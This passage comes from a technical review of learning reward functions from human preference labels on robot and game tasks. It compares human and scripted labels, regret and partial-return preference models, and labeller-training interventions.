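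$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}.$$

With an error rate of 40%, this factor is 25, so it takes about 25 single labels to replace one perfect label. Taking the majority of 50 judgements lowers the error rate to about 10% and the factor to about 1.5, but each label then requires 50 judgements, so replacing one perfect label takes 77 judgements in total. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller panels and for more reliable people.

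| People per query | Label accuracy if each is right 60% of the time | Judgements per perfect label | Label accuracy if each is right 80% of the time | Judgements per perfect label |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60% | 25 | 80% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 65% | 34 | 90% | 4.8 |
| 5 | 68% | 38 | 94% | 6.4 |
| 50 | 90% | 77 | almost 100% | 50 |

Collecting one label per query requires the fewest labels in both cases, and the advantage over a panel of 50 grows as people become more reliable. Because the calculation uses an upper bound for classifiers, its results are useful for comparing the options but not for predicting how many labels a walker needs. It also assumes that new queries take no effort to produce, which is nearly true in preference-based reinforcement learning because the agent produces new clips all the time. Apple's team had enough queries to discard about half of the labelled ones in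 each round.

In the simple model of agreement above, $(1-2\eta)^2$ equals kappa. It therefore takes about ten single labels to match one perfect label at a kappa of 0.1, and about 2.2 at a kappa of 0.45. By this estimate, single labels would have been inefficient in the first round but quite efficient in the last.

Research on classifiers broadly supports spreading labels over more examples. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) found, in theory and in experiments, that labelling many examples once works better than labelling a few repeatedly, if workers are reliable enough and examples are cheap. *Quantity vs Quality* (2022) found that training on majority labels works better than training on every individual noisy answer, but both methods used the same examples. That result applies when repeated answers have already been collected, and doesn't show that paying for them is better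 than labelling new examples.

Another way to use repeated answers is to keep the proportions instead of taking the majority. Suppose 30 people prefer the first clip and 20 the second. The majority label is $(1,0)$, the same as for a unanimous vote, and the loss keeps falling as the reward model raises the first clip's total further above the second's. If the label is $(0.6, 0.4)$, the loss is lowest when the first total exceeds the second by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$, so the reward model learns that the clips are close.

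According to the theory in *How many labelers do you have?* (2022), it is better to keep the individual votes when the model represents uncertainty well enough. The theory predicts that with majority labels, a model's probabilities become less accurate as the number of votes per example increases. Apple's team trained only on majority labels, so it may have left useful information in its 280,000 judgements unused.

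### When the errors aren't independent

The 90% figure for a majority of 50 assumes that people make different mistakes. Suppose instead that each person is right 70% of the time on three quarters of the queries, but only 30% of the time on the rest, because those clips are misleading. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall. The majority is right on almost all the ordinary queries and wrong on almost all the misleading ones, so its accuracy is about 75%, and adding more people wouldn't improve it.

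Robot videos may well cause such shared mistakes. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that helps people compare robot movements. Its preliminary study, with 12 participants, suggested that people may overlook less noticeable features of a task and form biased criteria.

A more refined vote can give some people more weight than others. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, estimate each labeller's reliability from how the labellers' answers vary together, without knowing the right answers. They tested this on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 labellers, most with error rates between 15% and 40%, a range chosen to resemble the 12% to 37% that an earlier study had found among people.

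On a walking task, the weighted vote made fewer errors than a simple majority in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. For a crowd of 15 in which the difference was about four points, the resulting policies also earned higher returns on all three tasks. The method requires everyone to answer every query, which the Apple participants didn't do, and assumes that their errors are independent. If most of a crowd overlooked the same feature, the weighting would treat their agreement as a sign of reliability.

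In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen combine people's feedback at a later stage. Participants rate an agent's behaviour in real time, and the software converts the ratings into preferences. The voting version combines reward models from many users to form consensus preferences, instead of asking everyone about the same clips. In three environments, its policies outperformed even those trained on expert-designed reward functions. Because the voting version uses many people's feedback, its advantage over models trained on one person's feedback may come partly from having more data.

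### Results for a small team

A laboratory with one to five labellers can't predict its results from the Apple study, because the crowd labels were majority votes, which contain much less random error than one person's answers. In the first round, where the crowd had its clearest advantage, individuals agreed with each other only slightly more than chance. If the simple model is roughly right, a single person's labels would have been wrong about a third of the time, and the advantage over the scripted teacher might have disappeared.

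But some of the disagreement may have come from people having different standards. Labels from one person who applies the same standard throughout could be more consistent than single answers drawn from a large crowd. The two possibilities lead to opposite predictions, and the published scores aren't enough to decide between them.

The team could use the existing votes to measure how much the majority vote contributed, by drawing one of the 50 answers to each query at random and retraining the policies. Repeating this with three or five answers per query would show how quickly the benefit grows. To learn about a single consistent labeller, they would need new data, because few participants can have answered enough queries on one task.

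*MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) found similar results with human and scripted labels, but its labellers judged something simpler than movement. In MENTOR, one policy chooses intermediate goals and another controls the agent's movements to reach them. People compared pairs of these goals, which appeared as coloured circles on a map in a navigation task. Their answers differed from the script's on 10% to 20% of queries in this task and another in which a robot arm pushes a block.

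Policies trained on human labels learned about as fast as those trained on scripted labels, and much faster than those trained without labels. Zhou and colleagues conclude that scripted labels could replace human ones in their other experiments. But they did only one run per task with human labels, compared with five with scripted labels.

The method is also unusually tolerant of poor labels. The policy that controls movement doesn't use the reward model, so a labelling error can lead to a badly chosen goal but doesn't directly affect how the agent moves. The agent reached full success after an average of 3,522 episodes with no labels, 1,820 with about 180 scripted labels, and 1,406 with about 2,800. Since fifteen times as many labels shortened training by less than a quarter, the effect of a 10% to 20% disagreement rate would be hard to detect in a single run.

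## A few hundred expert labels on fixed datasets

The Apple experiment left open whether human and scripted labels would rank several methods in the same order. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) compared three reward models on both kinds of label, using 12 offline datasets and providing the human labels themselves. The three models scored fairly close together with scripted labels, but the two simpler ones fell well behind with human labels. Later work suggests that poor tuning explains part of the gap.

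### 4,600 labels from the researchers

The datasets cover three kinds of task. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a medium or large maze. In the locomotion tasks, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d must move forward. In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can to a bin. Kim and colleagues drew pairs of segments at random and watched them as three-second clips of 100 steps each. They picked the clip in which the robot did more to achieve the task, or called the two equal.

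| Datasets | Labels per dataset | Human time per dataset |
|---|---:|---|
| AntMaze, medium mazes (2) | 100 | up to 10 minutes |
| AntMaze, large mazes (2) | 1,000 | 1 to 2 hours |
| Locomotion, medium-replay (2) | 500 | up to 10 minutes |
| Locomotion, medium-expert (2) | 100 | 1 to 2 hours |
| Robot arm, one skilled operator (2) | 100 | up to 10 minutes |
| Robot arm, six operators of mixed skill (2) | 500 | up to 10 minutes |

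These times imply very different labelling speeds. In the large mazes, a label took 3.6 to 7.2 seconds, close to the contractors' pace in 2017. Giving 500 labels in ten minutes leaves 1.2 seconds per label, less than half the length of a clip. Unless the reported time is too low, the labellers decided before the clips ended or played them faster than real time. On the medium-expert datasets, a label took 36 to 72 seconds, at least 30 times as long as at the fastest pace.

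The behaviour in the clips may explain some of this. Medium-replay data comes from the training record of a partly trained policy, so many pairs probably include a fall that makes the better clip obvious. Medium-expert data mixes equal amounts of behaviour from an expert policy and a partly trained one, so about half of random pairs show the same policy twice. In those pairs, the labeller has to compare two similar gaits by steadiness, energy use and distance.

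Difficulty alone can hardly explain the times, though. If the easier half of the pairs took three seconds each, the other half would have needed 69 to 141 seconds on average, enough to watch a three-second clip more than 20 times. Kim and colleagues don't explain the times, which may include breaks or setup. Taken at face value, they mean that 100 labels on good behaviour took at least six times as much human time as 500 labels on mixed behaviour. A team that estimates the hours it needs from the number of labels alone could be badly wrong.

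### Three ways to score a segment

The simplest of the three reward models is a small neural network that scores each step from the current state and action alone. It adds up the scores with equal weight, as in the Bradley-Terry formula that Christiano and colleagues used. The second is an LSTM, which carries information forward from step to step, so its reward for a step can depend on what happened earlier in the segment. It also adds up the rewards with equal weight.

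The third model, which gives the study its name, uses a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. It also takes earlier steps into account, and it gives each step a weight. The predicted probability that a person prefers segment 1 is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t w_t^1\, \hat r_t^1\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t w_t^1\, \hat r_t^1\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t w_t^2\, \hat r_t^2\right)}.$$

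The reward $\hat r_t$ depends only on the segment up to step $t$, while the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment. The network computes the weights by distributing one unit of attention from each step over all 100 steps. A step's weight is the average share it receives, so the weights in a segment add up to 1.

Suppose that in one clip an ant walks towards the goal for three steps, earning a reward of 1 each time, and then flips over, for a reward of −1. In the other clip, an ant creeps forward and earns 0.3 on each of four steps. With equal weights, the first clip scores 0.5 and the second 0.3, so the model gives the first a 55% chance of being preferred. If the flip has a weight of 0.7 and the other three steps 0.1 each, the first clip scores −0.4 and its chance falls to 33%.

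Kim and colleagues chose this design because people watch a clip from start to finish, so early events can affect how they judge later ones, and because psychological research suggests that remarkable moments dominate people's judgements. In two AntMaze segments the researchers examined, the learned weights peaked at such moments, including a turn towards the goal and a flip.

However, a model that scores each step alone could predict the same preference in the example by giving the flip a reward of −5 instead of −1. The weights also affect the policy only indirectly, because they help the model fit the labels but the policy trains on the rewards $\hat r_t$ without them.

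### Scores with human labels

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm, trained policies on the rewards from each of the three models, with eight runs per dataset. On AntMaze and the locomotion tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On the manipulation tasks, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

The models differed most on AntMaze. The per-step model averaged 20.16, the LSTM 24.29 and the transformer 49.35, compared with 58.79 for policies trained on the task reward. In one of the large mazes, the LSTM's policies never reached the goal.

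On the Hopper medium-replay dataset, the per-step model averaged 11.56 with a standard deviation of 30.27, roughly what one run scoring 92 and seven runs near zero would produce. The LSTM averaged 57.88 with a standard deviation of 40.63, which would fit five good runs and three failures. The transformer averaged 84.54, slightly better than the 83.06 achieved with the task reward, and its standard deviation was 4.07. A team that trained only one policy with the per-step model would probably have concluded that its 500 labels were useless.

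IQL assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action, but the LSTM's and transformer's rewards also depend on earlier steps. Kim and colleagues tried giving the policy some of this history by including the previous step's predicted reward, but the results got worse. The transformer's average fell from 49.35 to 37.79 on AntMaze and from 83.72 to 76.91 on locomotion, perhaps because the algorithm's settings suited the standard case.

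### The same models with scripted labels

In an appendix, the researchers repeated the experiment with a scripted teacher. Each score in the table is the average over four datasets.

| Tasks | Labels | Per-step model | LSTM | Transformer | Task reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AntMaze | Human | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| AntMaze | Scripted | 26.31 | 38.97 | 50.00 | 58.79 |
| Locomotion | Human | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
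| Locomotion | Scripted | 79.60 | 85.56 | 80.10 | 84.37 |
| Manipulation | Human | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |
| Manipulation | Scripted | 77.31 | 73.37 | 77.63 | 78.56 |

Over all 12 datasets, switching from scripted to human labels lowered the per-step model's average from 61.1 to 51.8 and the LSTM's from 66.0 to 54.7. The transformer averaged 69.2 with both, so its lead grew from 8 points to 17 over the per-step model and from 3 to 15 over the LSTM. On locomotion, the LSTM was the best of the three with scripted labels but finished 13 points behind the transformer with human labels.

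A scripted test is likely to make the per-step model look better than it is, because the script gives every step equal weight, which matches the model's assumption about people. Human labels may not weight steps equally, so they also test that assumption.

But the changes on individual datasets were large and went in both directions. Hopper medium-replay accounts for almost half of the per-step model's total drop, and two datasets account for about 70% of the LSTM's. The per-step model did better with human labels on four of the 12 datasets. The transformer's stable average combines a gain of 30 points on Hopper medium-expert, a gain of 19 in one large maze and a drop of 25 in the other. The eight runs on each dataset shared one set of human labels, so their spread understates the uncertainty.

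The published table also contains errors, though they are too small to affect the comparison. It gives the LSTM and the transformer identical scores on the first AntMaze dataset, and two of the scripted AntMaze averages differ by up to half a point from the averages of their rows.

### An ant that walks away from the goal

Kim and colleagues also compared the human and scripted labels directly and found high rates of disagreement in all three kinds of task. They attribute this to context that the scripted teacher ignores. In one AntMaze query, the script picked the wrong clip because it did not account for the direction the ant was moving, which the human labeller noticed. In another, it picked the clip in which the ant was closer to the goal but had flipped onto its back. A scripted teacher for Walker2d likewise ignored a fall.

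The task reward in AntMaze is zero except near the goal, so a scripted teacher that used it would score most pairs as ties. The script in the AntMaze examples prefers the closer ant, so it must be using something else, probably the distance to the goal. Some of the disagreement on AntMaze may therefore come from this crude substitute for the task reward.

People were also instructed to mark down an ant that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to it than the other ant. A program with access to the ant's position could follow the same rule about direction. As with the upright posture of the Ant in 2017, the example is stronger evidence for the value of a better criterion than for the value of human judgement.

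Summed rewards may explain people's choices poorly. For example, an ant near the goal is in a good position even if it is walking away. A person who rejects that clip is judging the ant's decisions, perhaps by how far they fall short of the best available decisions. But the disagreement rates don't show whether the labellers were applying such a standard or making mistakes.

### The effect of tuning

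*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) found that the per-step model can cope with human labels, despite what these results seem to show. It used the same human labels and policy algorithm, but with its own carefully tuned version of the per-step model. The model's average rose from 11.56 to 70.20 on Hopper medium-replay and from 57.75 to 103.0 on Hopper medium-expert, far above the transformer's 68.96 on the latter.

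Across the eight locomotion and manipulation datasets, the original per-step model averaged 67.6 with human labels and 78.5 with scripted ones. The tuned version averaged 83.7 with human labels, compared with 79.2 for the transformer. On these tasks, better tuning raised the average more than switching from human to scripted labels. The comparison isn't perfect, because Hejna and Sadigh used five runs instead of eight and took the transformer's scores from the earlier study. Their results on Hopper medium-replay still had a standard deviation of 35, so some runs probably still failed.

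They credit the improvement to tuning and to training on random stretches of each labelled segment, a form of data augmentation that gives the model more examples per label. This augmentation works easily with models that score each step alone, but it doesn't suit models that depend on the whole history.

In a separate test, Hejna and Sadigh also found that the policy did worse when the reward model trained for too few or too many steps. With too many, the model fits the particular labels instead of the pattern behind them. Such overfitting could do more damage with human labels, because the model also memorises the labellers' mistakes. This might explain why an imperfectly tuned model looked acceptable with scripted labels and failed with human ones, but neither study tested this explanation.

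To find the right stopping point, researchers usually set aside some labels and check the model's predictions on them. With only 100 labels, each one set aside is a noticeable loss. Hejna and Sadigh avoid this problem by training the network that estimates long-term value to agree with the labels directly, without a separate reward model. Their method averaged 79.2 on the eight datasets, the same as the transformer, with less than a tenth as many parameters and about half the spread between runs.

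They didn't test AntMaze, where the transformer had its largest lead over the per-step model, so memory and weights may still matter there. On the other tasks, the architecture no longer looks like the main reason for the gap between human and scripted results.

### A baseline that did worse with scripted labels

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They combined the transformer reward model with two policy algorithms, IQL and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions that don't appear in the dataset. Human and scripted labels gave similar results with IQL, but with CQL, scripted labels gave much worse results than human ones.

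Since both baselines used the same type of reward model, the difference must come from how the two algorithms responded to the learned rewards. An and colleagues don't investigate the cause. They include the scripted test only for reference, and conclude from it that researchers shouldn't treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

On six locomotion datasets with human labels, CQL scored only modestly below IQL, averaging 62.2 against 67.8. With scripted labels, CQL looked much worse compared with IQL. In the earlier study, scripted labels had made the per-step model and the LSTM look better. Scripted tests can therefore either exaggerate or hide the difference between two methods, and no fixed correction would turn a scripted score into a human one.

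An and colleagues' method also has no reward model. They first train a network to predict which of two segments a person would prefer, then use it to label many more pairs from the unlabelled data. The policy learns to choose actions closer to those in the preferred segments than to those in the rejected ones. A simple version of the predictor could give very different answers for two overlapping segments that a person could barely tell apart, so they added a penalty that keeps its predictions for such pairs near 50%.

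With human labels, this method averaged 78.8 on the locomotion datasets, 11 points more than the transformer with IQL. On two datasets in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, each with 100 human labels, it averaged 75.7, while IQL trained on the task reward reached 52.6. The choice of learning method can evidently matter more than whether the supervision comes from people or from the task reward.

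Their experiments also make the transformer look less reliable. They ran the official code on the same 500 labels for Hopper medium-replay and got an average of 59.7 with a standard deviation of 25.8, while Kim and colleagues had reported an average of 84.54 with a standard deviation of 4.07. Weaker policy training doesn't seem to explain the lower score, because IQL with the task reward scored higher in the new runs than in the old ones (100.5 against 83.06). With only 200 labels, the transformer's policy learned to stand still.

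### Experts who knew what the method was for

Kim and colleagues labelled the data themselves because they expected crowd workers to give noisy answers and thought control tasks needed people who knew robotics. An and colleagues did the same for the datasets that had no human labels yet. This is realistic for a small laboratory teaching its own robot, but it provides little evidence about labels from people unfamiliar with reward functions. Other researchers have since tested the same three architectures on crowd labels.

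The labellers also knew the theory they were testing. They had designed a model in which a single event can outweigh the rest of a segment, and their instructions were to let a fall or an unsteady landing outweigh the distance covered. All three reward models learned from the same labels, so the labellers couldn't favour one directly, but their labels may have suited the transformer better than an outsider's would have.

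They scored the policies by the task reward, reasoning that experts' preferences should match it. On locomotion, the instructions resemble the task reward, which combines forward speed, low effort and staying upright. On AntMaze and the manipulation tasks, the score mostly depends on whether the robot succeeds, as on Meta-World. Any remaining mismatch could lower all the results from human labels, but it can't easily explain why three models trained on the same labels scored so differently.

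The researchers also judged the AntMaze policies by eye, without knowing which reward model had produced each one. They preferred the transformer's policies to those of both other models. This supports the ranking without relying on the task reward, though the judges had also designed the method and supplied the labels. The test included only policies trained on human labels, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer them to policies trained on scripted labels.

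The AntMaze benchmark also has a serious bug, according to An and colleagues. The recorded data uses a new random goal in each episode, but the test environment always uses the same one. When they corrected this, the average score of IQL trained on the task reward fell from about 61 to 7, and they left AntMaze out of their main results. The bug affected all three reward models, so it doesn't explain their ranking by itself. But it makes the transformer's clearest advantage hard to interpret, because a high score may partly reflect how well a policy suits a single fixed goal.

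These labels have become a common test set. Hejna and Sadigh used them, and so did An and colleagues. *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) also uses them, and its published code includes separate versions for scripted and human labels. Reusing the labels makes methods easier to compare, but it also means that several claims about learning from people depend on the same few labellers and, for some tasks, on the same 100 answers.

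## What people compare when they choose between two clips

A scripted teacher adds up the rewards in each clip, but a labeller who rejects an ant near its goal because it is walking away seems to be judging something else. To find out what, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people the exact reward for every move in a simple driving game and then asked them to compare clips (*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, 2022). Because everyone had learned the same goal, any differences between their labels and the script's mostly reflect how people compare clips, whereas in the earlier experiments such differences could also mean that the labeller had a different goal.

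### Partial return and regret

The partial return of a segment is the total reward collected during it:

$$\text{partial return}(\sigma) = \sum_t r_t.$$

Scripted teachers compare partial returns, and the usual Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people do too.

Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret instead, which is how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour from its starting point. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state, meaning the total reward that an optimal policy would still earn from there. If every action has a predictable result, then

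$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

The part in brackets is the best total that is still possible after the segment. A segment of optimal actions has a regret of zero, and any mistake makes the regret positive. The probability that a person prefers segment 1 is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\text{regret}(\sigma^1) - \text{regret}(\sigma^2)}}.$$

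The paper's main example is a grid in which an agent has to reach a goal and every step gives a reward of −1. Two clips show two steps each, so both have a partial return of −2, but both steps are optimal in one clip and neither is in the other. Suppose both agents start four steps from the goal, where the value is −4. The agent that heads for the goal ends in a state with a value of −2, so its regret is $-4 - (-2 - 2) = 0$. The agent that walks away ends in a state with a value of −6, so its regret is $-4 - (-2 - 6) = 4$. People would choose each clip half the time under the partial-return rule, but would choose the optimal one 98% of the time under the regret rule.

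Regret also reflects dangers that haven't yet lowered the reward. In another of the paper's examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash, while another car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the second, which has the lower regret.

When chance affects the results, the general formula is

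$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big],$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. This version ignores luck. A lottery ticket that happens to win has a high partial return, but buying it still has positive regret because it was a bad bet.

The regret rule would explain some of the human labels in the 2017 experiments. In Enduro, the contractors gave credit to a car that closed in on another without passing it, which hadn't scored yet but ended the clip in a better position. However, the rule assumes that people can recognise good play, and labellers didn't always do so. In Pong, they overvalued the intermediate step of hitting the ball.

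### What summed rewards leave open

Labels based on partial returns have another weakness, even when a script gives them without error. If the clips are equally long, the labels don't determine the reward's zero point. This is harmless when all episodes have the same length, because adding a constant to every step then benefits every policy equally, but it matters when reaching a goal ends the episode. In the grid, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 leaves the labels the same but makes avoiding the goal forever the best policy.

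Noise-free labels can also fail to show how large a reward is. Suppose an agent can choose a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should refuse. In both cases, a scripted teacher that compares single outcomes ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, so the agent can't learn from these labels whether to gamble, however many it gets.

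Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based labels don't have these problems. Unlimited regret-based labels on every possible pair of segments are always enough to identify the optimal policies, with or without noise.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

In the driving game, a van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move costs $1, or $2 on brick roads. Coins add $1 and roadblocks cost $1. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and either one ends the game. Participants learned these rules on practice maps, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. The team designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route.

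The team collected data from 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They excluded 58 people who did poorly on a test of the rules and 35 who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The other 50 people provided 1,812 labels. The experiments cost $2,145, or $1.18 per usable label, compared with the 2017 estimate of less than a cent. Higher pay explains part of the difference, but the team also had to pay for teaching and for the people it excluded.

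### How well each rule predicted the answers

Knox and colleagues found that the regret rule predicted people's answers better than the partial-return rule, but neither predicted individual answers well. They measured each rule's average cross-entropy loss on labels it hadn't been fitted to. The loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to giving people's actual answers a probability of about 56%, 54% and 50%.

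The researchers also fitted a more flexible rule with separate weights for the value of the starting state, the partial return and the value of the final state. Its loss was 0.55. With the partial return's weight set to 1, the final state's value had a weight of 0.94 and the starting state's value had a weight of −0.53. People therefore cared about where a clip ended almost as much as about the rewards in it, but they adjusted for where it started only about half as much as the regret rule assumes.

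Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, didn't improve any of the three rules. The team had already excluded people who seemed inattentive, so this addition might help with a less carefully selected group.

The gap between the rules may be smaller on ordinary clips, because the team deliberately included many pairs on which the two rules favour different clips. Such pairs separate the rules more clearly than pairs on which they agree.

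### Policies trained on 18 to 1,812 labels

To see how the number of labels affects the policies, the team divided the human labels into training sets of different sizes and learned a reward function from each set under each rule. They called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1.

With about 18, 36 or 91 labels, the regret rule produced near-optimal policies more often than the other rule. With 181 or more, both rules always produced near-optimal policies, though those learned under the regret rule usually scored slightly higher. When the team applied the learned rewards to 100 other maps, they found no significant difference between the rules. The main benefit of the regret rule with human labels was therefore that it needed fewer of them to produce near-optimal policies on the original map.

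The researchers also tested the rules on 100 randomly generated maps. They used each rule to learn policies from labels that a script had produced by following the same rule. The table gives the number of maps on which the learned policy was near-optimal.

| Scripted labels | Regret rule | Partial-return rule |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
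| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

In a further test, the team trained each rule on labels based on the other. Both did worse, and the regret rule's performance fell more. A benchmark with an ordinary scripted teacher would therefore put a regret-based method at a disadvantage, even if that method learned better from people.

The choice of clips could matter more than the rule or the number of labels. With the first 1,437 human labels the team collected, the regret rule scored 0.999, but the partial-return rule scored −12.7, far worse than random driving. Both clips in each of those pairs had the same number of moves before the game ended, so the labels couldn't show whether an extra move costs money or earns it.

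The team then collected labels on extra pairs, including some in which one clip ended earlier than the other. They counted the time after a clip ended as zero reward, which fixed the zero point of the reward. Removing only the pairs with early endings lowered the score back to −12.7. The partial-return rule worked with 181 labels on a suitable mix of clips, but not with 1,437 labels that lacked that mix.

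### What it costs to compute regret

Calculating the partial return only requires summing the clip's rewards, but calculating regret requires the value of each state under the current reward model. Each training update changes the reward model and therefore these values, so calculating regret exactly would require finding the optimal policy again after every update.

Knox and colleagues approximated $V^*$. Before learning, they generated 70 driving policies and calculated how often each would be expected to encounter things such as coins and brick roads from every square. These expected counts are called successor features. Multiplying them by the rewards in the current model gives the value of each policy, and a smoothed maximum of the 70 values approximates $V^*$.

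This was still slower than using partial returns, and the loss fluctuated so much that the researchers kept the reward function with the lowest loss instead of the final one. The method also depended on a small grid and a reward made up of six known features. To use it on a walking robot, researchers would first have to find suitable features and a useful set of policies. The team hadn't tested it with neural networks.

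Ordinary methods assume that people compare partial returns, but they can still learn something useful from people who choose by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mismatch. Regret is also a sum over steps, so the usual formula can fit the labels by scoring each action by how far it falls short of the best one. In the grid example, a step towards the goal would score 0 and a step away −2. These scores, called optimal advantages, can guide a policy well on the map where people gave the labels, but different moves may be optimal on another map.

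### Getting people to follow the learner's rule

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025; RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the learner's rule instead of fitting the rule to people. They note that contrastive preference learning, a method based on regret, avoids the repeated value calculations by learning a policy directly. But partial returns are still simpler to use for learning a reward function, and most research relies on them.

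All their experiments had a control group, and most used the delivery game:

- **Displayed totals.** The interface showed each clip's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it. In the main round, 39 people saw partial returns, 43 saw regret and 42 saw neither. A further round had 25, 22 and 8 people.
- **Training.** Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised with feedback. They then labelled 50 pairs each by that rule.
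- **Training for a new game.** Another ten people per group had the same training, but then labelled clips from a spaceship game with different rewards.
- **Question wording.** Nine people per group answered "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"
- **Question wording with chance.** Ten people per group labelled clips from a version of the game in which tunnels moved the van to random places. One of the questions targeted the change in expected return, which is like regret but includes the effects of luck.

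The table shows how often people's answers matched each rule when the team applied it without noise.

| Intervention | Target rule | Control group | Intervention group |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Displayed totals | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed totals | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training for a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
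| Training for a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question wording | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question wording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question wording with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Question wording with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Displaying the totals and training people for the same game both had significant effects for both rules. In the new game, only training in partial returns worked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that it was too tiring to calculate regret and also learn a second game. On a seven-point scale, people trained in regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained in partial returns. They were also less confident that they could calculate the quantity they had learned.

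Changing the question significantly affected only how well people's answers matched partial returns. With the tunnels, neither question significantly changed how well answers fit its target rule, but the question aimed at the change in expected return made answers fit the regret rule better. The groups in the training and wording experiments were small, and the significance tests compare individual answers, so one or two unusual labellers could have influenced the results.

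People who learned neither rule finished in about half the time of those who were trained, and the team paid $3.75 per person in the wording experiment, compared with $7.50 in the training experiment. But regret training may reduce the share of people who have to be excluded. The team excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. At those rates, ten usable labellers would cost about $83 with regret training and $71 without training. The groups are too small to be sure that training caused the difference.

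### Did better-fitting labels produce better policies?

In most comparisons, the intervention labels led to near-optimal policies more often than the control labels did. When the totals were displayed, this was true for both rules at every training set size, except that the two sets of labels did equally well for partial returns at the largest size.

The groups that were shown totals also labelled a different mix of clips from the control group. Pairs in which one clip ended early made up 46% of labels in the partial-return group and 41% in the regret group, but only 21% in the control group. Since the partial-return rule needs such pairs, some of its improvement may have come from the clips rather than the display.

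The training experiment used the same pairs for every group. Training people to judge by regret improved the policies learned under the regret rule, but learning under the partial-return rule often failed even with labels from people trained to follow it. The team attributes this to a shortage of the pairs that learning under that rule requires. When they added 50 script-labelled pairs in which one clip ended early at the destination, the partial-return rule did better with every group's labels.

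Policies also improved in three cases where people's answers didn't fit the target rule significantly better. These were regret training for the new game, the question about decision-making in the ordinary game, and the question aimed at the change in expected return in the game with tunnels. Closer agreement with the rule can't easily explain those gains, which may be due to chance or to some other effect of the intervention on the labels.

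### The objection that people become scripted teachers

A person who follows the partial-return rule perfectly gives the same labels as an ordinary scripted teacher. Training people to follow the rule could remove the differences that make human labels worth collecting. It also complicates comparisons between human and scripted labels. The instructions for the 2017 Atari clips and the rewards displayed in *Residual Reward Models* probably complicated them too.

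The objection is hard to answer when people are shown reward totals, because software that can show the true reward could label the clips itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that this intervention is only a proof of concept. They reply that their other interventions change how people express their preferences, but not the underlying reward function. A scripted teacher needs a written reward, whereas a trained person could apply the same rule to a goal that nobody has written down. Even if the two labellers in *LEMUR* had both learned to judge only what happens within a clip, one would still have preferred speed and the other calm motion.

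This reply is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it because the team taught everyone the same reward. They do address the narrower concern that the interventions simply helped people understand the reward better. If so, one group's labels should have fitted both rules best. But each group's labels fitted its own target rule best in the displayed-totals, training and wording experiments. To test whether people's own goals survive the training, researchers would need labellers with different goals who could judge whether the resulting policies met them.

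People also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The partial-return group averaged 4.2 and the regret group 6.3. The partial-return group must often have given answers that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. A learner that assumes partial returns can still learn correctly from these answers, but they would mislead anyone who reads them as people's overall judgement of the clips.

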